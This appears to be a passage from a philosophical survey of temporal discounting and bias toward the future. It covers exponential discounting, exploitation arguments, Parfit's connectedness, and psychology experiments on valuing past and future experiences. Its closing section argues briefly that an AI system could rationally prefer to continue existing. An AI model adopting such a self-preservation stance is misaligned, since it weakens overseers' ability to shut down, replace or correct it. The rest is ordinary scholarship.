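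At the start, Erin and Hal discount the extra month equally. Hal gives a pleasure in one month a weight of 1/3 and a pleasure in two months a weight of 1/5, so the extra month multiplies the weight by 0.6. A month later, when the extra month would begin immediately, it multiplies the weight by 1/3 for Hal but still by 0.6 for Erin.

Hal is more patient than Erin about some delays. He gives a pleasure a year away a weight of 0.04, while she gives it about 0.002. An exponential discounter sticks to her plans, but they may be terrible.

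Most people seem to be more like Hal. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, describes the usual experiment, in which people choose between $100 now and $120 in a week, and then between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Many take the $100 in the first choice but would wait the extra week in the second. Psychologists and economists have proposed dozens of formulas for this pattern, many not strictly hyperbolic, and Callender notes that none fits all the data.

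### Why the argument for exponential discounting needs stationarity

Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting into economics in 1928 and 1937, both denied that people ought to discount this way. Economists came to treat it as the rational standard after Strotz proved in 1955 that only an exponential discounter will always confirm her earlier plans. Anyone else may reverse her preferences, and others could then exploit her.

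Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, illustrates the danger with the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She minds a day's delay much more when it is close. If a unit of wellbeing is delayed from tomorrow to the day after, she values it at only 0.2 of what it would have been worth to her tomorrow, but if the one-day delay starts two days from now, the unit keeps 0.8 of its value.

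Suppose Alice will have 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday if she makes no trades. On Monday, she can give up 20 Wednesday units for 30 more on Thursday. The 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts. On Tuesday, she can give up 40 Thursday units for 10 more on Wednesday. The 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts again and ends up with 50 units on each day. A temporally neutral person would have accepted only the first offer and ended up with 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. Ahmed adds that Alice would make both trades even if she knew in advance that both offers were coming.

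The example relies on an assumption about how Alice's preferences on Monday relate to her preferences on Tuesday. To see what it is, we need to separate three conditions:

- *Delay consistency*: at any one time, delays of the same length reduce the value of a good by the same proportion, whenever they begin.
- *Stationarity*: a person discounts in the same way at every date, so if a day's wait halves the value of a pleasure for her today, it will also do so next year.
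- *Time consistency*: her preference between two goods with fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach.

(The names vary. These are mostly Ahmed's, while Callender calls the second condition "invariance" and uses "stationarity" for the first.)

The economist Yoram Halevy showed that any two of these conditions imply the third. Erin satisfies all three. Hal satisfies only stationarity, since he uses the same formula at every date. But we can't tell from his preferences today that he will reverse them. If he becomes more patient over the next month and then multiplies the value of the 10 units by 0.6 instead of 1/3, they will be worth 6 to him and he will wait as planned.

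Ahmed gives a formula for someone who becomes more patient at just the right rate. On day 0, she gives a pleasure on day 2 two thirds of the weight of a pleasure on day 1, but she gives a pleasure on day 9 nine tenths of the weight of a pleasure on day 8. When day 8 comes, a day's wait still costs her only a tenth. In general, on day t, the factor for a delay that starts in T₁ days and ends in T₂ days is

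(1 + t + T₁) / (1 + t + T₂)

Since t + T₁ and t + T₂ are just dates, she has in effect given each date a fixed weight. Her preference is tied to the calendar, like Garfield's dislike of pain on Mondays, so nobody can exploit it as time passes.

Most discounting experiments question people only once, so they can show that someone violates delay consistency but not that she will change her mind. Callender reports that in the few studies that asked people again later, a substantial number violated stationarity, and many of those who changed their minds had not violated delay consistency.

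To show that only exponential discounting is rational, then, one has to show that violating stationarity is irrational. Otherwise the argument shows only that it is irrational to discount non-exponentially in the same way at every date.

### Ahmed's defence and Pettigrew's reply

Ahmed argues that if Alice violates stationarity, how much she cares about her near future depends on the date. On 1 January 2016, she might care less about what happens nine days later than she does on 1 June 2017. He asks why the length of time she has already lived should affect how much she now cares about her future.

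Podgorski reports Pettigrew's reply that Alice may have a reason that has nothing to do with the date. Parfit suggested that a person may care less about a future self to whom she is less closely connected. On this view, if Alice knows that she is more closely connected to her next-day self on Monday than on Friday, she will discount the next day less on Monday. She violates stationarity, but only because her connections differ. For example, a woman whose child is born on Monday will remember that day long after she has forgotten Friday.

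Podgorski adds that a critic of stationarity need only claim that violating it is permissible, not that anyone has a reason to violate it. And we usually think people may change what they care about over time. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene similarly asks why one person must always keep to the same discount rate if two people can rationally discount at different rates.

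These replies seem right. Ahmed's question is a good objection to someone who grows more patient for no reason, but it depends on the assumption that preferences need reasons. Many people turned to exploitation arguments because they wanted to criticise near bias without that assumption.

Podgorski suggests a way to avoid requiring stationarity. If someone with a bias is committed to endorsing the same bias at later times, we can ask whether she *would* be exploitable if she kept it. Hal would be, so he might be irrational already, whether or not he becomes more patient next month. But it is hard to say what endorsing a later preference involves, which is also a problem when the argument is used against future bias.

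### Discounting by connectedness

The argument from exploitation does not apply to exponential near bias. It can still be used against near bias more generally if the best justifications for near bias support only non-exponential forms. Ahmed tries to show that Parfit's justification supports only those forms.

Parfit concluded that a person can rationally care less about her more distant future, since psychological connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods. A pleasure in thirty years matters less to her because the person who will enjoy it will share fewer of her memories, aims and traits, not because of the time itself.

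Ahmed objects that connectedness doesn't fade at a constant rate. He compares a person's psychological connections to a lump of metal made of equal numbers of polonium and uranium atoms. Each kind of atom decays at a constant rate, but polonium decays very quickly and uranium very slowly. The lump therefore loses its original atoms quickly at first, then more slowly once most of the polonium has gone.

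Suppose Alice loses half of her present memories and a fifth of her present character traits each day. Ahmed chose unrealistically fast rates to keep the example simple. If memories and traits count equally, her connectedness to her future self falls as follows.

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | Proportion of the previous day's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
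| 1 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 44.5% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 31.9% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 0.80 |

If Alice weights her future wellbeing by connectedness, a day's delay matters less to her the later it begins. This violates delay consistency, so she is exploitable if she also satisfies stationarity. The conclusion follows whenever a person has at least two kinds of connection that fade at different constant rates, whatever the exact numbers.

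The proportions would still vary if Alice gave some weight to continuity. In Parfit's theory, a future person either is continuous with Alice or isn't, so continuity acts like a connection that never fades while she lives. If continuity made up half of her concern, the proportions for the first three days would be 0.83, 0.88 and 0.91.

Ahmed also considers a person who weights future wellbeing by how likely she is to be continuous with whoever receives it. On plausible assumptions, this gives a constant discount rate. But it amounts to discounting for the chance that she won't survive, which isn't near bias.

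Pettigrew's reply still applies to a person whose connections fade faster from some days than from others, since she needn't satisfy stationarity. But someone's days might all be much alike, each leaving the same mixture of lasting and passing memories. She would then discount in the same way every day, and offers like the ones Alice received would leave her worse off. Defending her requires denying, as Pettigrew does, that exploitable people are always irrational.

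Some psychologists explain impatience by saying that our decisions combine an impatient mental system with a patient one. Even if each system discounted exponentially, their average would not be exponential, by the same arithmetic that Ahmed uses. This might help to explain why people discount as they do, although psychologists dispute the division into two systems.

### Whether weaker connectedness justifies weaker concern

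Podgorski thinks we don't need the arithmetic, because connectedness doesn't decline steadily. He imagines that a hormonal disruption is about to change his personality severely for a week. He would then be more closely connected to himself in a month than in three days, so Parfit's view would support a bias *against* the near. The same is true of a student who is about to spend a few years as a radical socialist and then return to her present opinions. On Parfit's view, someone whose psychology never changed much would also have no justification for near bias.

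A follower of Parfit can accept this, since Parfit never claimed to justify a preference about time as such. But the follower must explain why a pleasure should matter less to a person because her future self will no longer have her present memories or beliefs. Podgorski points out that we would find it morally suspect to care less about other people's suffering because they don't share our beliefs.

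McMahan supports the view with an example. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would cure you, but you would lose all your memories and your character would change completely. You would then have about sixty happy years. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that taking the treatment is rational, and he explains this doubt by our weak connection to the person who would live those years.

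If all the years are equally good, refusing the treatment would mean that sixty weakly connected years count for less than five closely connected ones, so each later year would have less than a twelfth of the usual weight. Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment if they were sure they would survive it. He also offers another explanation for reluctance, that people may reasonably favour their current goals over their later ones. A patient might refuse because she wants to finish her work and spend her last years with people she still remembers, even if she doesn't think later pleasures matter less.

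To separate the two explanations, Podgorski describes a case in which Jekyll needs an operation next week and also has to take a pill that will suppress his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will hurt for one hour if he has it the day before the pill takes effect, and for two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connectedness can reduce the weight of a year of happiness to a twelfth, it should easily reduce the weight of Jekyll's pain to less than half, and he should choose the longer operation. But Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter one.

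McMahan could answer that Jekyll will get his memories and personality back, while the patient who takes the cure won't. But if concern depends on how closely connected Jekyll is now to the person who will feel the pain, it isn't clear why his later recovery should matter. So the case seems to count against discounting pain by connectedness, even for readers who would refuse the cure.

Pettigrew defends such discounting by comparing temporal neutrality to utilitarianism. Critics say utilitarianism alienates people from their own projects by requiring them to weigh everyone's projects equally. Pettigrew thinks neutrality similarly alienates a person from what she cares about now, because it gives equal weight to future selves with different values.

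Podgorski responds that whether a sacrifice alienates us depends on which concern it serves. If he will come to love competitive underwater hockey, he might find it alienating to make sacrifices for that now. But he wouldn't mind making sacrifices for that future self's philosophical ambitions, because he shares them. Hardly anyone stops wanting pleasure and wanting to avoid pain, so the worry about alienation gives little support to discounting future pleasure and pain.

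Even if connectedness doesn't justify near bias, it may help explain it. Podgorski cites a 2017 paper by Oleg Urminsky as evidence that how closely connected people feel to their future selves affects how much they discount. If we presume that widely shared dispositions are reasonable, this supports Parfit a little. But this feeling may not match how many of their memories and traits will last. And someone who cares less about her future because it will belong to a different sort of person may be making a common mistake.

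### Dorsey and partiality towards near selves

Dorsey's defence of near bias relies on his comparison with partiality towards friends and family, and on the claim that most of us have the closest bonds with our near-future selves. It doesn't depend on counting memories and traits.

Podgorski doubts that we have the right kind of bond with our future selves. We may owe our parents gratitude for raising us, but our future selves haven't done anything for us. Friends share experiences and make each other implicit promises, but we haven't shared more with ourselves next week than with ourselves in ten years. Some philosophers think we may favour the people close to us because only we can give them certain goods, such as a parent's attention, but near-biased people favour the near future for pleasures of any kind, however they get them.

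Dorsey suggests that caring deeply about someone is itself a reason to favour her. This has the same difficulty here as it has with future bias, because taking the earlier pleasure doesn't show that people love the self they will be next month more than the self they will be in ten years. He also faces a version of Ahmed's objection, since there is no reason to expect such bonds to weaken at a constant rate.

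### Callender's argument from neutrality

Callender approaches exponential discounting from the opposite direction, by trying to derive it from temporal neutrality. He distinguishes two things neutralists might mean. *Tensed* neutrality says that it shouldn't matter where an event lies in relation to the present. *Tenseless* neutrality says that its date shouldn't matter in itself. His argument, in the terms used above, is as follows:

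1. If a person is neutral about tense, her preference between two goods with fixed dates won't change as the present moves. So she is time-consistent.
2. If she is neutral about dates, her preferences won't change when we move the goods and the present together along the calendar. So she satisfies stationarity.
3. Time consistency and stationarity together imply delay consistency.
4. Delay consistency, with some standard assumptions about preferences, implies exponential discounting.

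To illustrate the third step, suppose that on Monday a woman is indifferent between one chocolate on Wednesday and two on Thursday. By stationarity, on Tuesday she will be indifferent between one on Thursday and two on Friday. By time consistency, she must also be indifferent between these on Monday. So on Monday, a day's delay halves the value of a chocolate, whether the delay is from Wednesday to Thursday or from Thursday to Friday. The same reasoning applies to every later day, so the discount factor for a delay of D days is one half to the power D.

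Callender uses both kinds of neutrality but has doubts about them. People change as they get older, and someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee isn't irrational. Dates matter too, because of birthdays, wars and financial crises. He finds it very unpromising to set aside everything that gives a date its importance and consider only time itself. He prefers the philosopher Katie Steele's suggestion to include a date's importance in the value of the good, so that champagne on a birthday is a better good than champagne the day after. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2018), he had already put together what he considered the best case for exponential discounting and concluded that other forms are often rational.

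Neutralists instead think the discount rate should be zero. Greene describes someone who would take one cookie today over two tomorrow, but two cookies in eight days over one in seven. A neutralist thinks the first choice is irrational on its own, because it gives up a cookie merely to have one sooner. Social scientists usually object only to the combination of choices, and permissivists don't object at all. Replying to Callender's earlier paper, Greene says that using neutralist arguments to support exponential discounting is like quoting an anarchist, who thinks all taxation is theft, to support a flat tax.

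Callender agrees that zero is one of the discount rates his argument allows, and that a stricter kind of neutrality would rule out all the others. But the first step of his argument relies on only part of what neutralists believe. Erin's preference between two future pleasures doesn't change as time passes, so she meets his test for neutrality about tense. Neutralists would still object that she gives a pleasure today more weight than an equal one next month just because today's is nearer.

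As Podgorski points out, the argument therefore can't persuade anyone who isn't already a neutralist. But a full neutralist has no reason to adopt a positive discount rate. The argument is mainly useful for showing that an exponential discounter, like a neutralist, can compare any two future goods without considering what day it is.

### One function for past and future

Economists usually discount only from the present onward. We can also apply the formula for exponential discounting to past events by treating them as having a negative delay, but Callender notes that the result is the opposite of what people prefer. Erin multiplies by 0.6 for each month forward, so she would have to divide by 0.6 for each month back. A pleasure from a month ago would count 1.67 times as much as one now, and a pleasure from a year ago about 459 times as much.

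A factor above 1 would reduce the weight of the past, but only by increasing the weight of the future. With a monthly factor of 1.25, a pleasure a month ago has a weight of 0.8, but a pleasure a year ahead has a weight of about 14.6. Someone who discounted this way would keep postponing her pleasures. The only exponential function that doesn't inflate either the past or the future has a factor of 1, which is complete neutrality.

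We could instead give experiences less weight the further they are from the present, in either direction. Parfit's view would lead to something like this, since we are less connected to our distant past as well as to our distant future. But this kind of discounting isn't time-consistent. Suppose Erin multiplies the value of a pleasure by 0.6 for each month between it and the present, and can have either 5 units of pleasure in one month or 6 in two. She now values them at 3 and 2.16, so she chooses the 5. Three months from now, the 5 would be two months in the past and the 6 would be one month in the past. She would then value them at 1.8 and 3.6 and wish she had chosen the 6.

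A separate rule for each direction would fit future bias better. Erin could keep her factor of 0.6 for the future and give every past pleasure half weight. Her preference between two pleasures won't change while both are ahead of her, but it can change once one is over. If she can have 6 units in one month or 8 in two, she will choose the 6, because they are worth 3.6 to her now and the 8 are worth only 2.88. Once the 6 are over, they will be worth 3 to her, while the 8 she turned down would have been a month ahead and worth 4.8. She will then have the same kind of regret as Jack after his French dinner.

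Economists can reply that this regret is harmless, since Erin can't go back and choose again. They need her plans to be consistent, and she will never reverse a plan while both options are ahead of her. But Callender gives an ordinary case where discounting the past could affect a choice. Someone might be able to negotiate a lower price for a service she has already received than for one still to come. Miller, Norton and Latham, in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, also question whether a theory of discounting can ignore the past.

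If economists included the past and required time consistency there too, they would have to call future bias irrational. Time consistency allows a person to prefer pleasures sooner, provided she discounts at a constant rate, but it does not allow her to care less about a pleasure because it is over. This is the reverse of the hybrid view, on which near bias is irrational and future bias is not.

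## Experiments on how people value past and future

Callender's suggestion that people might bargain down the price of a service once it is over resembles a well-known set of experiments. In *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008), the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people how much money an event was worth, and varied whether it was in the past or the future. For more than a decade, these experiments were almost the only experimental evidence philosophers had about future bias.

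### Prices for past and future events

Caruso, Latham and Miller (2024), in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, separately describe the 2008 paper's several studies, which had different results. In every row below except the last, each person considered either a past event or a future one, not both.

| Event | What people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Their own boring data entry | their pay | 60% more for future work |
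| A stranger's boring data entry | the stranger's pay | no difference |
| A woman's suffering after a drunk-driving accident | her compensation | 42% more for future suffering |
| A stay in a friend's holiday home | the price of a bottle of wine for the friend | 37% more for a future stay |
| Boring data entry, with the past and future versions side by side | pay | no difference |

People also felt more strongly about future events than past ones, and this difference in feeling statistically accounted for the difference in price.

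The price a worker asks for a job is an indirect measure of future bias, because she can still turn down next month's job but not last month's. That gives her a practical reason to ask more for next month's job, even if she doesn't care whether the work is in the past or the future. Bargaining can't explain the accident victim's compensation, though, because she isn't negotiating a price for her suffering.

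People set equal prices when they saw both the past and future versions, so Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson concluded that people consider it irrational to value the two differently. iCog's *Is the future more valuable than the past?* argues that this apparent irrationality counts against some attempts to explain the difference in value by the nature of time. But people may have set equal prices just to look consistent.

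Later researchers have had trouble finding the gap. Caruso, Latham and Miller report that Halabi and colleagues (2022) repeated the data-entry study and found no gap for people's own work or for a stranger's. They also found none in their own study, in which 856 people set pay for five hours of data entry done by themselves, a friend or a stranger. They cite a 2019 study by Burns and colleagues that used a different method and found that adults valued the past more. UCLA Anderson Review describes experiments in which children gave the future more weight by the age of nine or ten. The gap may be real in some situations, but it is too unreliable to show that people generally care less about the past.

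### How much extra pain people accept

In more recent experiments, people say which of two things they would prefer to learn, as in Parfit's example of the operations. In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future*, participants imagine being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The food is bland except for one meal, which is the astronaut's favourite in one version and one he really dislikes in another. He wakes up and for a moment can't remember whether he had that meal yesterday or will have it tomorrow. Most people preferred the favourite meal to be tomorrow and the disliked meal to have been yesterday.

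When both options involve one meal, a preference that only breaks ties would be enough to produce this result. Greene, Latham and colleagues therefore made the amounts unequal in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (2021). The astronaut either had the meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or will have it once, tomorrow. Half of the participants answered for themselves and half for an astronaut called Freddie. The researchers recruited 522 people online and analysed the answers of 302, after excluding those who left questions unanswered or failed an attention check.

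| Meal | Preferred the worse total, to have the good meal ahead or the bad ones behind | Preferred the better total | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favourite | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Own most disliked | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's favourite | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |
| Freddie's most disliked | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |

Most people accepted ten bad meals in the past to avoid one in the future, as Parfit would have predicted. But most would not give up ten good meals in the past for one in the future. If every meal counts equally, the typical participant gave a past bad meal less than a tenth of the weight of a future one, and a past good meal more than a tenth. These figures are rough because the tenth bad meal may be easier to bear than the first. If ten bad meals are only five times as bad as one, the first result shows only that a past bad meal got less than a fifth of the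 weight of a future one.

*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes a 2022 study in which the same researchers looked for the point at which people stop favouring future pleasures. People preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as large, but not to a past one ten times as large. This suggests that people typically give a past pleasure between a tenth and a half of the weight they give a future one. Sullivan's claim that people give no weight to past experiences is clearly wrong about pleasures.

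Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, found a much weaker bias. They asked children and adults which of two characters they would rather be, for example one who had already had a painful injection or one who was about to have it. Adults chose the character whose pain was in the past or whose pleasure was in the future. But when there were two past events instead of one, about half of the adults and most of the children switched to the character with less pain or more pleasure overall. Someone who switches at two past events gives each of them more than half the weight of a future event.

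The two research groups disagree about whether people typically accept a worse total. In the experiments by Greene and colleagues, most people accepted ten times as much pain and half as much pleasure. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, only about half of adults accepted even twice as much pain or half as much pleasure.

### Memory and anticipation

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the characters in the 2020 study might remember their injections. A remembered pain can go on hurting someone, so people may have chosen one future injection to avoid two bad memories.

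In a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, participants imagined recovering from an illness that causes a week of memory loss. They had either received ten very painful injections during that week or would receive one next week. Most adults hoped for the ten past injections if the memories would never return, but adults were about evenly divided if the memories would soon come back. Many who hoped for the single injection explained that it was better than having to remember ten.

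*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports a similar test that used good- and bad-tasting medicines and allowed "no preference" as a third answer. In one experiment with 807 people, 60% hoped for ten bad tastes in the past when the amnesia was permanent and 54% when it was temporary, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment with 844 people, the figures were 57% and 45%, a significant difference. Memory made no significant difference for good tastes. Unpleasant medicine may not leave a memory worth avoiding, whereas ten agonising injections would.

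Two further experiments, with 764 and 790 people, tested whether people favour the future because they enjoy looking forward to pleasures and dread pains. The researchers encouraged some participants to imagine the coming taste and discouraged others. Those encouraged to imagine it were no more future-biased, and those encouraged to imagine their favourite food were more likely to hope for the ten past tastes. This is only weak evidence against explaining future bias by anticipation, because the instructions may not have changed what people imagined, as the researchers admit, and few people spend a week dreading five minutes of a bad taste.

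In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked how much people mind a pain and how much they mind remembering it. Participants compared one hour of painful treatment that they would remember with ten hours that they would permanently forget. Either both treatments were in the past or both were in the future, so nobody could choose between past and future pain.

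In the first experiment, with 325 people, 12% preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, compared with 34% when it was over. (These figures combine people who said what they hoped to hear with people who said which patient they would rather be.) This fits the idea that people care less about pain once it is past, which makes the memories relatively more important. Shardlow and colleagues note that dread may also have contributed, because ten hours of treatment are worse to anticipate than one.

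A second experiment, with 89 people, was only about past treatment, and participants could say they had no preference. Of these, 47% preferred the remembered hour, 33% preferred the ten forgotten hours and 20% had no preference. The researchers then asked those who preferred the forgotten pain how long it would have to last before they changed their minds. Most switched by about 25 hours, but about a quarter would never switch, even at 100 hours. This last group made up about 8% of all participants, and only their answers clearly suggest absolute future bias.

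Of the 29 people who preferred the forgotten pain, seven said that pain they would never remember wasn't unpleasant, because it was over. Ten said that if they couldn't remember it, then in some sense it hadn't happened to them. The second answer is about identity rather than time. Someone who gives it may care little about what Parfit's patient suffered yesterday because the patient has forgotten it, rather than because the operation is over.

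### How much depends on the question

Small changes to these experiments can greatly alter the results. In the original study with equal numbers of meals, people rated how much they agreed with a statement such as "I would prefer to learn that the meal was yesterday". In a follow-up, they moved a slider to show whether they preferred the meal to be yesterday or tomorrow, and this time they preferred the disliked meal to be tomorrow.

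*Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) suggests an explanation. The slider looks like a timeline, so people may feel they are choosing when the meal happens. They may also think a future meal could still turn out less bad, perhaps because the astronaut could save some of today's food. To test this, the researchers used the same slider with 341 people and included an event the astronaut could do nothing about, the release of embarrassing photographs on Earth. On average, people still preferred it to be in the future. The researchers conclude that people generally treat future events as less settled, whether or not they can think of a way to change them.

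If so, people weren't comparing equally bad events, and their answers don't show that they mind past pain more. But the original question may have had a similar problem that nobody noticed. Shardlow and colleagues told participants that both treatments carried the same risk of long-term damage. Yet of the 15 people who preferred one remembered hour because ten hours would be hard to bear, five explained that ten hours might have long-term effects on their mind or body. Evidently, the instruction didn't stop everyone from worrying more about the longer treatment.

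The results also depend on which answers participants can choose. Caruso, Latham and Miller described an implant that either caused a day of pain or pleasure two days ago or will cause it two days from now, and let people say they had no preference. Of all 834 participants, 34% were future-biased, 37% had no preference and 29% preferred the opposite of what future bias recommends. Even among people considering their own pain without special instructions, only 52% were future-biased. This is far from the near-unanimity that philosophers expected, although some participants may have chosen "no preference" to avoid thinking about an odd case.

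Someone who is neutral about time would prefer ten good tastes to one, whenever they occurred. Yet *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* counts people as neutral if they had no preference between ten past tastes and one future taste. Someone with no preference either gives each past taste a tenth of the weight of a future one or doesn't care about the tastes. About half of participants gave this answer about pleasant medicine, but their answers are not evidence that neutrality is common.

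Most of these studies recruited people online, many of them in the United States, and paid them a small fee. Caruso, Latham and Miller excluded nearly half of their participants for failing checks, which may have left an unrepresentative group. They note that people discount hypothetical and real money at the same rate, so imaginary choices can be informative. But that evidence concerns money that people could actually receive, and experimenters cannot change what participants have already experienced.

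### Judging for other people

Brink and Dougherty argue that future bias is suspect because people have it only about their own pleasures and pains. If the fact that a pain is past were a reason to mind it less, that reason should apply no matter who had the pain. The 2008 result about strangers' pay seemed to confirm that people are neutral between past and future when they consider others.

The newer experiments mostly contradict this. When the numbers of meals were equal, most people favoured the future for Freddie as well as for themselves, though less strongly for him. When the numbers were unequal, Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between people's choices for Freddie and for themselves. If anything, more people accepted the ten bad meals for Freddie. The study with the slider also found no difference.

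Greene and colleagues proposed that people favour the future for anyone whose point of view they can imagine. Freddie, who has a name, a job and a favourite meal, would be easier to imagine than an unspecified stranger doing data entry. To test this, Caruso, Latham and Miller asked participants about themselves, a best friend or a stranger, and had half of them first imagine that person's visit to the doctor in detail. Imagining the visit didn't make people more future-biased. Among those who skipped this step, 46% were future-biased about themselves, 36% about a friend and 32% about a stranger, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 60 to 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

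The claim that people are neutral about others therefore can't support an argument against future bias. A neutralist could still argue from a smaller difference between people's bias about themselves and about others, since the experiments don't show that the two are equal. But that argument would be weaker, because people might favour the future less for a stranger just because they care less about the stranger. These studies also don't vary whether the other person is nearby, so they don't test Hare's claim that a father's preference changes when he is at his daughter's bedside.

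Greene and colleagues suggest replacing the argument with one about pleasure and pain. If a real difference between past and future made past experiences matter less, it isn't clear why it should reduce the importance of pain so much more than that of pleasure. This asymmetry is better established than the one between oneself and others. In *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, 45% to 62% of people, depending on the group, hoped for ten bad tastes in the past rather than one in the future, but only 14% to 29% hoped for one good taste in the future rather than ten in the past.

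A defender of future bias needn't think that a single fact about time explains our preferences about both pain and pleasure. According to Caruso, Latham and Miller, Hoerl suggests that "future bias" is a name for several tendencies. One of them is relief, which people feel when a pain is over but not when a pleasure is. If relief is fitting, it might support a strong preference about pain and none about pleasure. The defender would then have to give up the claim that the same reason favours future pleasures, and still show that past pain matters less because relief is fitting.

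### What causes the bias

Philosophers and psychologists have mainly proposed three explanations for why people care more about their future than their past: they can't affect the past, they believe or feel that time passes, and they have stronger emotions about the future.

Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney (2020) tested whether people care less about the past because they can't affect it, using imaginary electric shocks with 1,462 people. Those who imagined being able to affect their past shocks were less future-biased, though the bias didn't disappear. The bias was also weaker when the past shocks outnumbered the future ones. This supports the view that people care less about the past partly because it is usually irrelevant to what they do. But Shardlow and colleagues suggest that people who imagine controlling the past start to think about their lives as a whole. If so, they are judging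 from a different point of view, and lack of control isn't what normally makes past pain seem unimportant.

Participants in the same survey also said what people *should* prefer. About as many said one should be future-biased as were future-biased themselves. This is some evidence that people endorse future bias, in contrast to the conclusion that they consider the difference in pay irrational. However, participants may just have approved of the preferences they had already reported.

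Latham, Miller, Tarsney and Tierney tested whether future-biased people believe that time really passes, or experience it as passing, and concluded that neither the belief nor the experience is likely to explain the bias. Someone can still argue that the passage of time justifies future bias, since people can have a reason without responding to it. But they can't then cite how common future bias is as evidence that people have noticed that reason.

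A feeling of movement may contribute to future bias even if beliefs about time don't. In *The Temporal Doppler Effect*, by Caruso, Van Boven and colleagues, future events felt closer than past events at the same distance, as if the future were approaching and the past receding. The difference disappeared when participants moved backward through a virtual space. The experiment measured only how close events felt, which is one possible ingredient of future bias.

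Psychologists have combined such findings into a single explanation. Future events seem to be approaching, and they seem more uncertain and controllable than past ones. We therefore pay more attention to them and feel more strongly about them, so we value them more. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a review by Van Boven, Caruso and Maglio that likewise traces the difference to several assumptions people make about time.

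Strong emotion might also help to explain near bias. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which people valued a sum of money less the longer ago they would have received it, so near bias seems to apply to the past as well. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* reports six studies with 1,077 people in total. People generally discounted gains more steeply than losses, and this difference was larger for future events than for past ones. The researchers linked this to what people felt when anticipating or remembering the event, and ruled out uncertainty and connection to past and future selves as explanations. If similar emotions drive both biases, a hybrid theorist can't dismiss near bias just because it is emotional. Money is an imperfect test, though, since someone can still enjoy spending money she received last year.

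Children's preferences don't fit neatly with any of these explanations. Lee and colleagues found that four-year-olds already prefer pain to be in the past, although very young children prefer pleasure to be in the past too. According to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, children start to feel more strongly about the future only at about six or seven. Four-year-olds are unlikely to work out how many unpleasant memories an injection would leave. So the preference for past pain may begin with something simpler, such as a tendency for bad events to hold our attention, and the other causes may strengthen it later.

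### Whether explaining the bias discredits it

Maclaurin and Dyke, and later Christopher Suhler and Callender (2012), trace future bias to an evolved habit of caring less about what we can't affect. An animal that worries about next week's danger can avoid it, but worrying about last week's danger wastes effort. Hoerl explains relief differently. He suggests that we evolved to feel it because looking forward to relief helps us go through with unpleasant but useful things, such as having a tooth repaired.

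Neutralists use such explanations to *debunk* future bias by arguing that its origin undermines our confidence in it. Greene and Sullivan, for example, think that emotions about the future distort our judgment of our own pleasures and pains, and that we judge better with some emotional distance. So they expected people to be neutral between other people's past and future experiences. The results about Freddie are a problem for this explanation as well as for the argument from other people's pain, unless participants felt as strongly about Freddie's meals as about their own.

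Whether an explanation debunks the bias depends on what it says people are responding to. If people favoured the future because they correctly expected to dread pains more than they would mind remembering them, their preference would be reasonable. It also wouldn't be future bias, since they would be counting all the pleasure and pain, including the dread and the remembering. The experiments on memory and anticipation give little reason to think this fully explains the preference.

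*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* suggests that an explanation based on emotion and attention would be more damaging. A pain feels less intense when we imagine it as past than when we imagine it as future, even if it is equally painful. If we then prefer it to be past because it *seems* milder, we are making a mistake. But Parfit's patient knows that yesterday's operation was just as painful and lasted nine hours longer, and he still hopes it was his. The explanation can show that his preference began with a misleading feeling, but not that he now holds it because of a false belief.

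The explanation based on control is harder to assess. The participants who became less biased when they imagined affecting the past seem to have been sensibly applying a habit of ignoring what they can't change. A neutralist can reply that this habit guides our attention, and that a pain doesn't matter less just because thinking about it is pointless.

Evolution also explains why we fear *future* pain. An animal that didn't would soon die, whether or not it had any reason to care about its future. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a preference, we should also doubt that tomorrow's pain matters to us, which neutralists don't want to accept. They can answer that we have an independent reason to fear future pain, because it will hurt, but no independent reason to mind past pain less. This answer assumes that the search for a reason to mind past pain less has failed, so debunking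 can't replace that search. The debunking argument is strongest against someone who has stopped searching and relies only on how reasonable the patient's hope seems.

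## What reasons an AI system could have to continue

Evolution explains why people want to go on living, whether or not they have good reason to. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems did not evolve, although many learned from text written by people, who did. What reason could an AI system have to prefer to continue?

A system could rationally prefer to continue even if future bias is irrational, because preferring to continue is not future bias. Someone who is neutral between past and future welcomes ten extra good years at the end of her life as much as a future-biased person does. They disagree only about how much past years count.

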